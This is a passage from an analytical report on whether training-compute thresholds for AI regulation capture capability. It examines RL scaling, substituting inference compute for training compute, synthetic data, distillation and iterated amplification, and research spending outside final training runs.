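The ceiling depended on choices that have little to do with the amount of compute. Calculating the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes to the training method mostly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner, and some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. The starting model also mattered a great deal, since the larger one overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Two developers could therefore report the same amount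 of RL compute and have very different models.

The curve has two further drawbacks for a threshold in FLOP. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in chip-hours, so a system that leaves fewer chips idle looks more efficient even when it performs the same operations. They also fixed the model and the training problems for each curve, and left a law combining pretraining compute, model size and RL data to future work. Heim and Koessler noted the lack of such a law when they advised regulators to count pretraining alone.

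The curve also doesn't show that longer training is the best way to improve a model that has stopped gaining. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models in which exponentially more training brought only marginal gains. Searching more systematically for solutions during training made better use of the compute. Models this small may not behave like frontier models, but the result fits the differences in ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found.

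### The dispute over how well RL scales

Ord thinks RL is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot AIME scores against RL compute and against inference compute. Over a roughly hundredfold increase in each, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. The later chart for o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew by a factor of 10,000. A comparison between the models is also consistent, since o3 had ten times as much RL as o1 and needed about a third of the tokens to match it.

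Ord then uses these slopes to compare RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that a hundredfold increase in training is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so a millionfold increase in RL equals a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. By Ord's estimate, developers have already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started from almost nothing. He expects gains to stop being cheap after perhaps another tenfold or hundredfold increase. He thinks RL's main contribution may have been teaching models to make good use of much longer answers, about 30 times longer in the case of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

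The slopes are the best-supported part of this argument, although they come from one company and mostly from one mathematics competition. The millionfold figure is much weaker because it combines two rules of thumb from different settings, and a small error in either exponent would change the result by orders of magnitude.

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagrees with Ord. He argues that the growth in answer length is a one-time step and that further gains will come from more RL. Dan Hendrycks has objected that RL makes models much better even when they write no more tokens than before. Ord's slopes also can't show whether RL raises the point at which extra thinking stops helping a model, because they come from the range where both methods still work. If RL does raise that point, it gives the model abilities that no amount of thinking would have given the earlier version.

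Longer rollouts could also explain some of the poor slope. If a model's answers lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of steps, the longer answers alone halve the slope, and a developer that held answer length steady could recover the difference.

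Experiments by Khatri and colleagues support parts of both positions. In most of their runs they capped the model's thinking at about 12,000 tokens, and scores still rose with RL compute, so RL does more than lengthen answers. When they raised the cap to about 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling, as Ord's account would suggest. DeepSeek reports that Speciale, a variant of V3.2 trained with a weaker penalty on long answers, reasons about as well as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. But DeepSeek also changed the variant's training data, so comparing it with V3.2 doesn't isolate the effect of length.

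No public result from 2026 appears to settle the question. A decisive test would be to train one frontier-scale base model with several widely spaced amounts of RL, then compare the versions both at equal answer lengths and with as much thinking as each could use. Only a few companies could afford this, and they keep their training curves confidential.

Epoch AI wrote of the first reasoning models that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, but by Ord's conversion, tripling RL compute is only as useful as multiplying pretraining compute by about 1.4. For the reference model, a tenfold larger RL phase would be as useful as multiplying pretraining compute by 2.2 by the same conversion, while spending the same extra compute on pretraining would multiply it by 2.4. A developer that accepted Ord's figures would have little reason to favour RL from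 that point on.

A developer would have a strong reason to scale up RL while the RL phase is still small. If the reference model's RL phase used 1% as much compute as pretraining, raising it to 10% would add 9% to total training compute. By Ord's figures, this would improve the model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 2.2. A cumulative count would include the RL phase, but would rise by only 9%.

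## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by using more compute on each task. A count of training compute excludes this, even if it covers the whole RL phase. The more that extra inference compute can improve a model's answers, the less informative a training threshold is.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and more agents

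The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers, so it can work in steps, detect mistakes and try other approaches. An agent does the same over many rounds of running commands and reading the results. The compute required grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. A 100,000-token answer from the reference model takes 2 × 10^16 FLOP.

Agents don't always do better when they work longer. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), Li, Ming and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 496 long tasks in web search, programming, reasoning and software tool use. They also varied the budget for five of the models, and told any agent that tried to stop early to continue until it had used its full budget. Most agents improved at first and then levelled off or got worse, sometimes losing answers they had found with a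 smaller budget. These models date from 2025, and more recent ones handle large budgets better, at least in the cybersecurity tests described below.

A developer can also run the model many times on one task and keep a single result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, called coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − s)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Across a set of tasks, coverage (the share solved at least once) rises more slowly because some tasks are much harder than others. If the model has no chance of solving half of them, coverage cannot exceed 50%, however many attempts it makes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise distinguishes errors that more samples can reduce from errors that come from the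 model's own limits.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows why picking out a correct attempt is often harder than producing one. Without a way to check answers, a system may return the most common one. If a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, extra samples make the system more likely to return the wrong answer. Bay and Yearick find that such a vote settles within a few dozen samples, after which more sampling uses more compute with little benefit. A test suite or a proof checker removes this limit because it can identify a rare correct answer. Li and colleagues found the same problem in agents, which often produced a correct solution among their attempts but failed to choose it.

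Finally, many agents can work together, dividing a task and checking one another's results. More copies produce more work, and in a simplified example from Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, doubling the number of copies doubles the output. It is less clear that a team can solve problems that a single agent with the same total budget cannot. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom report that a setup in which an agent could delegate to subagents did no better than a basic one on a set of open mathematical conjectures. That is only one kind of task, and a proof may be harder to divide than a large software project.

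### Ord's argument and the exchange rate behind it

Ord turned these methods into an objection to training thresholds. If inference can substitute for pretraining, a developer can stay below the threshold and make up the difference when running the model. Ord suggests a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

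His example gives a 10^24-FLOP model 10,000 times the usual inference. The rule converts those four orders of magnitude of inference to 2.8 of pretraining, making the model equivalent to one pretrained on about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or roughly the 10^27 he gives. The reference model would need 16% more inference per task to match a model pretrained on 10^25 FLOP, and 31 times as much to match one pretrained on 10^26. Epoch AI measured a tenfold improvement for reasoning models, which may already include part of the gain from extra inference, since about half of the improvement came from longer thinking. Multiplying the two gains in full would count some of the same inference twice.

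Ord's main caveat is that many techniques stop improving results beyond a certain amount of inference compute. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it, and raising this limit takes research and engineering. Ord expected developers to raise it quickly, and pointed out that OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. But o3 and o1-mini are separate models that were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that any one model can make good use of a 10,000-fold increase.

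In his first essay, Ord warned that inference scaling could "derail" governance by training thresholds. In a more moderate revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that regulators needn't abandon the thresholds, because models with more training compute also benefit from inference and the most capable models will probably still use a lot of both. This may be enough for a regulator who wants to find the leading models. It is less reassuring for a rival state that fears a particular ability, because a project could reach that ability while staying below the threshold, even if models trained with more compute remained ahead of it.

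The exchange rate in Ord's rule comes largely from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), which predates reasoning models. The paper covers five techniques: changing the balance between model size and training data, removing unneeded parameters, searching through possible moves in a board game, sampling repeatedly, and having the model reason step by step. Its estimates depend on the kind of task.

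| Kind of task | Training compute saved | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't require specific facts or narrow skills | About 1 order of magnitude | 1 to 2 orders |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or divide into easier parts | About 2 orders | 2 to 3 orders |
| Tasks with cheap checking and cheap parallel attempts | 3 to 4 orders | 5 to 6 orders |

Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the last of these only in programming and formal mathematics. Where answers were hard to check, repeated sampling could replace only about one order of magnitude of training compute, and doing so took about 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Techniques could sometimes be combined, but they tended to interfere, and Villalobos and Atkinson expected a combination to save at most two or three orders of magnitude. Ord's example, in which four orders of magnitude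 of inference compute replace three of training compute, therefore replaces more training compute than they estimated for ordinary reasoning tasks and uses less inference compute than they estimated for tasks with easily checked answers.

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the previous section suggest a worse rate. If longer thinking had the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by about 3, and the answers were about 30 times as long, then Anthropic used 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute to replace half an order of magnitude of training compute, a rate of three to one. This calculation combines two rough estimates by different researchers, so it is a reason for caution about the better rates but is too uncertain to replace them.

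### A test on published benchmark results

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) tested Ord's argument on a much larger set of models. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, and training compute from Epoch AI's database. The main analysis uses four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME competition, a broad set of expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, and a test of reasoning over long documents.

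For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by how many tokens the model had written, and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then grouped the models by training compute, in steps of half an order of magnitude from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and drew a curve for each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

To find an exchange rate between training and inference compute, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens each group of models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models at 10^24 FLOP of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens in total across the benchmark, and models at 10^25 needed 111,300. He states the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), but the two numbers differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but the smaller one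 means that less additional inference compute is needed to replace the same amount of training compute.

The table applies the various rates to the reference model, supposing that its developer wants to match a model pretrained on 10^26 FLOP.

| Source of the rate | Orders of inference per order of training | Extra inference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 1 to 2 | 11 to 120 times |
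| Ord's rule of thumb | 1.4 | 31 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 29 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from the token counts | 1.2 | 16 times |
| Rough calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | Over 1,000 times |

Ruiloba Portilla's rate is also uncertain because it counts tokens, and a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If both groups of models had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, a model with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third as many parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as many FLOP, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The groups are also wide. If they start at 10^24 and 10^25, the training compute of two models from different groups could differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. Most of the figures for closed models are also estimates.

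Ruiloba Portilla then grouped the models by the half-year of their release. Newer models generally scored higher with the same number of tokens, but the curves flattened in every period. The run with the most tokens usually didn't score best. The best-scoring runs tended to get longer over time, most clearly on AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, but the gain per additional token showed no consistent trend. He concludes that a given amount of training compute limits how much inference can add, and he doubts that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^27.

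The plateaus are weaker evidence than they look. Each curve joins the scores of different models, so a flat stretch means that the models that generated the most text weren't the best ones. It doesn't show that any one of them would have stopped improving with a larger budget. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten on any test where the best models score close to that.

A narrower comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day. The larger one had about nine times as much training compute, though the two are closer in parameters used per token (5.1 billion for the larger and 3.6 billion for the smaller). Ruiloba Portilla compared them at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five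 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more.

The larger model generally benefited more from extra thinking on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference replaces training less effectively on harder tasks, because a small model that gains less from each additional token is less able to catch up by thinking longer. Ruiloba Portilla writes at one point that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks. The evidence from this comparison is weak, because each slope comes from only two settings of one model.

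The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) includes it from the start, by choosing the model's size, its training data and the number of samples together under one budget:

total compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × samples

Here the second term gives the compute used per token of output. When the compute budget includes sampling, the best choice is a smaller model with more training data than the usual scaling laws recommend. A developer could use the reference case's 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, instead of one with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion. Each attempt would take half as much compute, so the developer could make twice as many attempts with the same inference compute, without adding to the training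 count. Developers are already moving in this direction. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that an influential scaling law recommends.

### Why the task matters

More thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned, which is why Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that require specific knowledge from their estimates. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks where a program can check the answer, where people would reason methodically, and where the work would take a person a long time. In a mathematical model from *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), drawing more samples and using a reward model to choose among them can be better than more training if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

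Tasks in AI research, the activity that matters most in a standoff over superintelligence, differ widely in how hard their results are to check. A program can test within minutes whether a new piece of chip software is faster, so an AI can try thousands of versions. Testing whether a new training method works at full scale, however, may take a large experiment for each idea. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that sampling many answers can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute, but only one when checking each answer takes a lot of resources.

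Cyberattacks are among the easily checked tasks, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular ran models on such tasks with larger token budgets, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical evaluations allow. Success rose by roughly the same amount each time AISI doubled the budget. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In AISI's later tests on simulated networks, the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

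These results are a better guide to long tasks than Ruiloba Portilla's results on exam questions. A single attempt at AISI's token limit can use about 30 times as many tokens as his 10^24 models needed for all of GPQA Diamond, although AISI's total may include text the model reads as well as text it writes. AISI cautions that the pattern may not extend beyond cybersecurity, and cites results from METR, another evaluator, that suggest it doesn't hold for all software tasks.

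AISI also found that older models gained less from the larger budgets. This supports the view that training limits how much inference compute a model can use, but it doesn't show that pretraining sets the limit. The newer models may gain more because of RL on long tasks, or because of something else that changed between generations. If RL is responsible, counting only pretraining compute leaves out both the RL compute and the larger inference budgets that RL makes worthwhile.

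### What more money bought in mathematics

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so software can check whether an answer is correct. Repeated attempts should work best on this kind of task.

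Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, for $218 and $247, and the other four models resolved none. At that rate, Adamczewski and Bloom estimated the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000. Astra failed on the other conjectures even though it spent nearly twice the intended budget, between $545 and $572 per attempt. It exceeded the limit because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices and the researchers' software underestimated the cost.

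They then tried Astra again with larger budgets and other setups, which raised the total to five solutions. One disproof cost $405 in one attempt and $1,384 in another, while Astra resolved two conjectures in only one of three attempts each. The cost of the successful runs understates the cost of finding these solutions, because all the attempts together cost over $220,000, including 172 attempts on 56 conjectures that Astra never resolved. Spending about eleven times as much as the original run yielded two and a half times as many solutions. Budgets and setups varied too much to treat this as a scaling curve, but the result fits the pattern of large increases in inference compute producing modest gains.

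The test probably understates mathematical ability, because the model also has to write its proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The results went out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), solvers inside and outside Epoch AI had resolved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. The list doesn't give the compute used for the outside solutions, so readers can't separate the effect of a better model from that of more inference compute.

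### One costly answer and a million cheap ones

A company that serves the public has to pay for extra inference on every request. If the reference model gave a billion 10,000-token answers a day, it would use 2 × 10^24 FLOP. With 31 times as much inference per answer, the daily total would be 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly seven times the compute of the pretraining run. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to respond by selling versions that are cheap to run and keeping stronger, more expensive ones for themselves or a few customers. They thought companies might use the stronger versions to speed up their own AI research.

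A strategic project may need only a few answers, such as a way into a rival's network or a better training method, and it can use each one many times. For the reference model, using 100,000 times the usual inference on a single problem takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/45,000 of its pretraining compute. On H100 chips at the 3% utilization estimated earlier for generation, this would take about 1,900 chip-hours and cost less than $4,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A project could afford thousands of such attempts, and would reach the plateau long before it ran out of money.

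Inference compute is harder to substitute for training compute if the project needs a large workforce. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 copies of an AI doing research. If each copy of the reference model wrote 100 tokens per second, the group would occupy about 6,700 H100s at 3% utilization and use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. By Ord's rule, raising each copy to the level of a model pretrained on 10^26 FLOP would take about 210,000 chips and 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year. A small project below the threshold could therefore produce a few answers at that level, but could not run a large research staff at that level.

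The second option is becoming cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000, so only the direction is reliable. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* also reports that agentic inference capacity rose 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity rose 2.6-fold. Developers can avoid paying for long reasoning on every task by using the resulting answers to train a model that needs less of it.

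## Compute spent on data generation, distillation and experiments

A developer can turn inference into training data by giving an existing model a large inference budget on hard problems, checking its attempts and keeping the best. The developer then trains a successor to produce those answers directly, and the successor may solve harder problems when it also has a large inference budget. A count limited to the successor's own training omits the compute that produced the answers, because that compute was inference, even though the answers change the successor's parameters.

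### Answers as training data

Ord presents this as a possible remedy for a shortage of good text. In late 2024, unnamed employees of leading laboratories told reporters that larger pretraining runs were bringing only modest gains. The indexed web still held about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-level model trains on, but much of that text was of poor quality. Court documents showed that Meta's Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, a pirate library of books, because the team couldn't reach GPT-4's level without those books.

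A reasoning model could supply better data. It can generate many proofs or programs, and software can pick out the ones that work. Ord thinks a similar method might work for essays, with a model writing many drafts, editing them over several rounds and keeping the most original and least flawed. A model could also grade human-written text so the developer can discard the worst.

With more good data, pretraining runs could start growing again. That creates no new difficulty for a compute trigger, since the larger runs would cross it. But the trigger would still miss the cost of generating the data, which compares with the cost of training on it as follows:

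generation / training = (2 × teacher's parameters × tokens generated) / (6 × student's parameters × tokens kept)

This assumes that the student trains on each token once. If the teacher and student are the same size, generation takes more compute than training when the teacher writes more than three tokens for each one kept. In *Spend Wisely*, a study of repeated training on synthetic data, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) also note that generation often takes more compute than training.

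Suppose the developer of the reference model pretrains a successor of the same size, again on 15 trillion tokens. To supply 1 trillion of these, the reference model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps one in ten. The pretraining run still takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold. Generating the data takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold.

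Published compute figures are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pretraining budget, and calls this a relatively extreme case. At that proportion, generating data for the reference model would take about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than its whole RL phase.

Developers also generate tasks for RL. Fang and colleagues' system, RODS, does this during training. A second model, eight times as large as the one in training, writes variants of tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. A basic variant takes 9 to 15 calls to the larger model for planning, writing and checking. On a test of using software tools, the trained model scored 56%, compared with 50% when it trained only on the original 400 tasks. It scored 51% when the starting tasks were chosen at random, so most of the gain came from choosing tasks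 of the right difficulty.

Eight chips generated the tasks and another eight ran the training, each group for 56 hours, so data synthesis and training took 448 chip-hours each. The figures are equal because Fang and colleagues split the hardware evenly, and a different split might have worked as well. They say that synthesis took fewer operations because it involved no updates, but their cost breakdown gives no FLOP totals. The larger model also uses about eight times as many operations per token as the smaller one.

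### Iterated distillation and amplification

Ord's bolder claim is about repeating a cycle of amplification and distillation. Amplification gives a model more inference so that it performs better, and distillation then trains a model to get similar results without the extra inference. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

1. The starting network, M0, takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Its parameters were random, so it knew nothing about Go.
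2. Two copies of M0 play 25,000 games against each other, using a search through possible moves and replies. The search calls the network thousands of times and uses its estimates to decide which lines to explore. It finds better moves than the network does alone.
3. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choice of moves and to predict the winner of each game. The new network, M1, is better than M0 but not quite as good as M0 with search.
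4. The search now uses M1, which makes it stronger again, and its games provide the training data for M2. The cycle continues until the network can no longer learn anything useful from the search.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero with search was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. After 40 days it had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means about ten-to-one odds of winning. Ord infers that the process took 1,960 rounds, but the 4.9 million games he cites would make only 196 rounds of 25,000 games each.

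Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Distillation had made a network that began with no skill much stronger, but search still added more than 2,000 points. A developer that distils a model's reasoning may likewise still need a lot of inference to get the best performance.

When a game-playing system uses search to generate its own training data, nearly all the compute goes to generation. If the search calls the network 1,000 times to choose a move, producing one training position takes 1,000 forward passes, while training on it once takes the equivalent of about three. Counting only the training updates would therefore include about 0.3% of the total compute.

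For a language model, Ord suggests starting with a model like GPT-4o, letting it reason at length, and training the next version to give the final answer without the hidden reasoning. Each round might be much shorter than the gap between major pretraining runs. Ord says this would arguably be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities, and could raise general intelligence instead of skill at one game. A company could also make its best internal model much stronger without outsiders knowing.

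A trigger that counts only pretraining and updates might miss the compute spent generating training data. By Ord's rule of thumb, 31 times the usual inference would raise the reference model's answers to the level of a model pretrained on 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that in each round the developer keeps 100 billion tokens of final answers and discards 30 tokens of reasoning for each one kept. Generation then takes 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP per round and training takes 6 × 10^22. After five rounds, pretraining and updates would total 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold, while the full total would be about 1.38 × 10^25. These figures don't establish whether the successor would reach the higher level.

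Ord says the process could fail by levelling off quickly, needing ever larger models, taking too many rounds or requiring years of engineering, and that it might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Go is an unusually favourable case because every game has a definite winner. A successor trained on a model's most common answers would also learn the model's common mistakes if there were no way to check those answers. Other researchers have found that training on unfiltered synthetic data can make models worse.

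Even with a good filter, later rounds may need more compute. Yang and colleagues analysed a loop in which a model generates examples, a reward model selects which to keep, and the model trains on those. They proved that keeping the same number of examples every round can leave the model permanently below the best achievable score, because random errors in the updates never shrink. In a simplified case, the best plan multiplies the number kept by a constant factor each round. Increasing the number also worked better than holding it constant in their experiments on image denoising and mathematical reasoning. If the number grew by 50% a round, the last three of ten rounds would use about 72% of all the data kept. A long loop could therefore use enough compute to cross a cumulative threshold, provided that the compute used for generation was counted.

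### Evidence that laboratories run such a loop

Developers have documented single rounds of training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's outputs to train V3 and specialist models' outputs to train V3.2. Ord also mentions suggestions that OpenAI trained o3 on many runs of o1, but he doesn't present this as established. None of these cases shows a laboratory repeating the cycle many times, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero.

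Ruiloba Portilla looked for indirect signs of a loop. He found trends towards smaller models and cheaper benchmark results, which also make high-quality reasoning much cheaper to generate. He concludes that the preconditions for a loop are in place but that his data can't show whether anyone is running one. The trends are weak evidence for a loop because they would also appear if companies only wanted to serve customers more cheaply.

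Stronger evidence would come from a series of models of similar size, each trained on its predecessor's best answers and tested with the same amount of inference compute. Larger models or more inference compute could not easily explain steady gains under those conditions. A laboratory could run this comparison internally, but an outsider would need the laboratory's training records.

### Teachers and reward models

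Distillation can also transfer ability from a large model, the teacher, to a small one, the student. In one common form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta used the same approach at a much larger scale, distilling the small and medium Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth.

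Suppose the reference model is the teacher, and the student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher makes one forward pass over those tokens to provide its probabilities.

| What the count includes | Total for the student (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9 × 10^23 |
| Student's training and the teacher's pass over the data | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| The above and half of the teacher's training | 9.1 × 10^24 |
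| The above and all of the teacher's training | 1.43 × 10^25 |

The teacher's pass over the data takes more than three times as much compute as the student's training, because the teacher is ten times as large. Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student puts the student's total over 10^25. But if the teacher has two students, a rule could reasonably assign half to each, and both would fall below the threshold. The developer could therefore bring the first student under the threshold by training a second, without changing the first. Assigning the full amount to every student avoids this, but it counts the same operations repeatedly and would put even a tiny student of a large teacher over the threshold.

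The teacher model often belongs to another company. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate data for phi-4. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude in a distillation campaign. MiniMax couldn't report Claude's training compute even if a rule required it, because Anthropic keeps that figure private. The compute used to generate the exchanges may have been small. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens at the reference model's compute per token, the total would be 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 0.3% of the European threshold.

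Reward models pose a similar problem. A laboratory may have to generate and score millions of responses to build one, and can then use it on several successor models or to filter pretraining data. OpenAI's researchers credited their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad partly to a "universal verifier", and the compute used to build such a general tool can't be assigned to a single model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 raises a related difficulty, because models generated entire practice environments for its training, including the tools, tasks and scoring rules.

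The compute used to run a reward model is easier to assign. If a judge as large as the reference model processed all 4 trillion tokens of rollouts once, it would use 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the same as generating them. The RL phase would grow from 1.4 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A judge that generated reasoning before giving a score would need more.

### The share of research spending in final runs

All of this compute supports particular models, but a laboratory also uses compute for experiments, failed runs and models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute went to the final training runs of released models. They count post-training as part of a final run.

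| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' total spending from the documents for their January 2026 stock-market listings. They matched this spending with models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for research before they release the results. They converted each model's estimated training FLOP into dollars, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. To reflect the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization, price and any undisclosed training compute.

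The error bars are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Even that is a low estimate, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its reported spending covers fees to outside providers but leaves out hardware it owns. Still, final runs would remain a minority of spending at all three companies unless the estimates were off by a factor of two or more.

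The shares also measure dollars rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, with more failed jobs and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs had three times the utilization of its other research, they would account for 9.6% of spending but about 24% of operations.

The reference model's final run takes 16.3 million chip-hours, including pretraining and RL. Based on the shares in the table, the developer would have used another 56 to 154 million chip-hours on other research. At 10% utilization, that would be 2 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2 to 5.5 times the European threshold. Some of this compute would have gone to other models, because a company's research budget rarely serves only one.

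More recent figures are less detailed. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split between training and research, so the filing doesn't reveal whether final training runs still use a small share of compute now that RL phases have grown.

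### Compute that forms a model and compute that informs it

Most research spending falls outside final runs, but this doesn't show that most of the compute that matters does too. Some compute produces results that change a model's parameters, such as synthetic data, a teacher model's probabilities and a reward model's scores. Other compute only informs the developer's decisions. For example, a laboratory might run a thousand small experiments to choose a learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and carry only that number into the final run.

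Denain and Wu's figures for spending outside final runs combine synthetic data with experiments. Some compute also changes category. A developer might train a small model to compare two data mixtures, which informs the design, and then use that model to filter the pretraining text, so that the same compute also helps to form the final model.

The distinction matters because the first developer to build a certain model may need all of its experiments, including the failures, while a later one can learn the results from publications, rumours or the finished model's behaviour. The later developer then needs little more than the compute that goes directly into its own version. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to test it.

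If a threshold counted experiments, two identical models could have very different totals because one developer did the research and the other copied its methods. The second developer's total would be lower, but its model would be equally dangerous. This is a good reason for a trigger based on what a model can do to leave out experiments and count the compute that forms the model, wherever it was spent. Experiments matter more to a state trying to judge what a rival will be able to build next year, since they may produce methods that make the next final run much more effective.

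### When AI agents do the research

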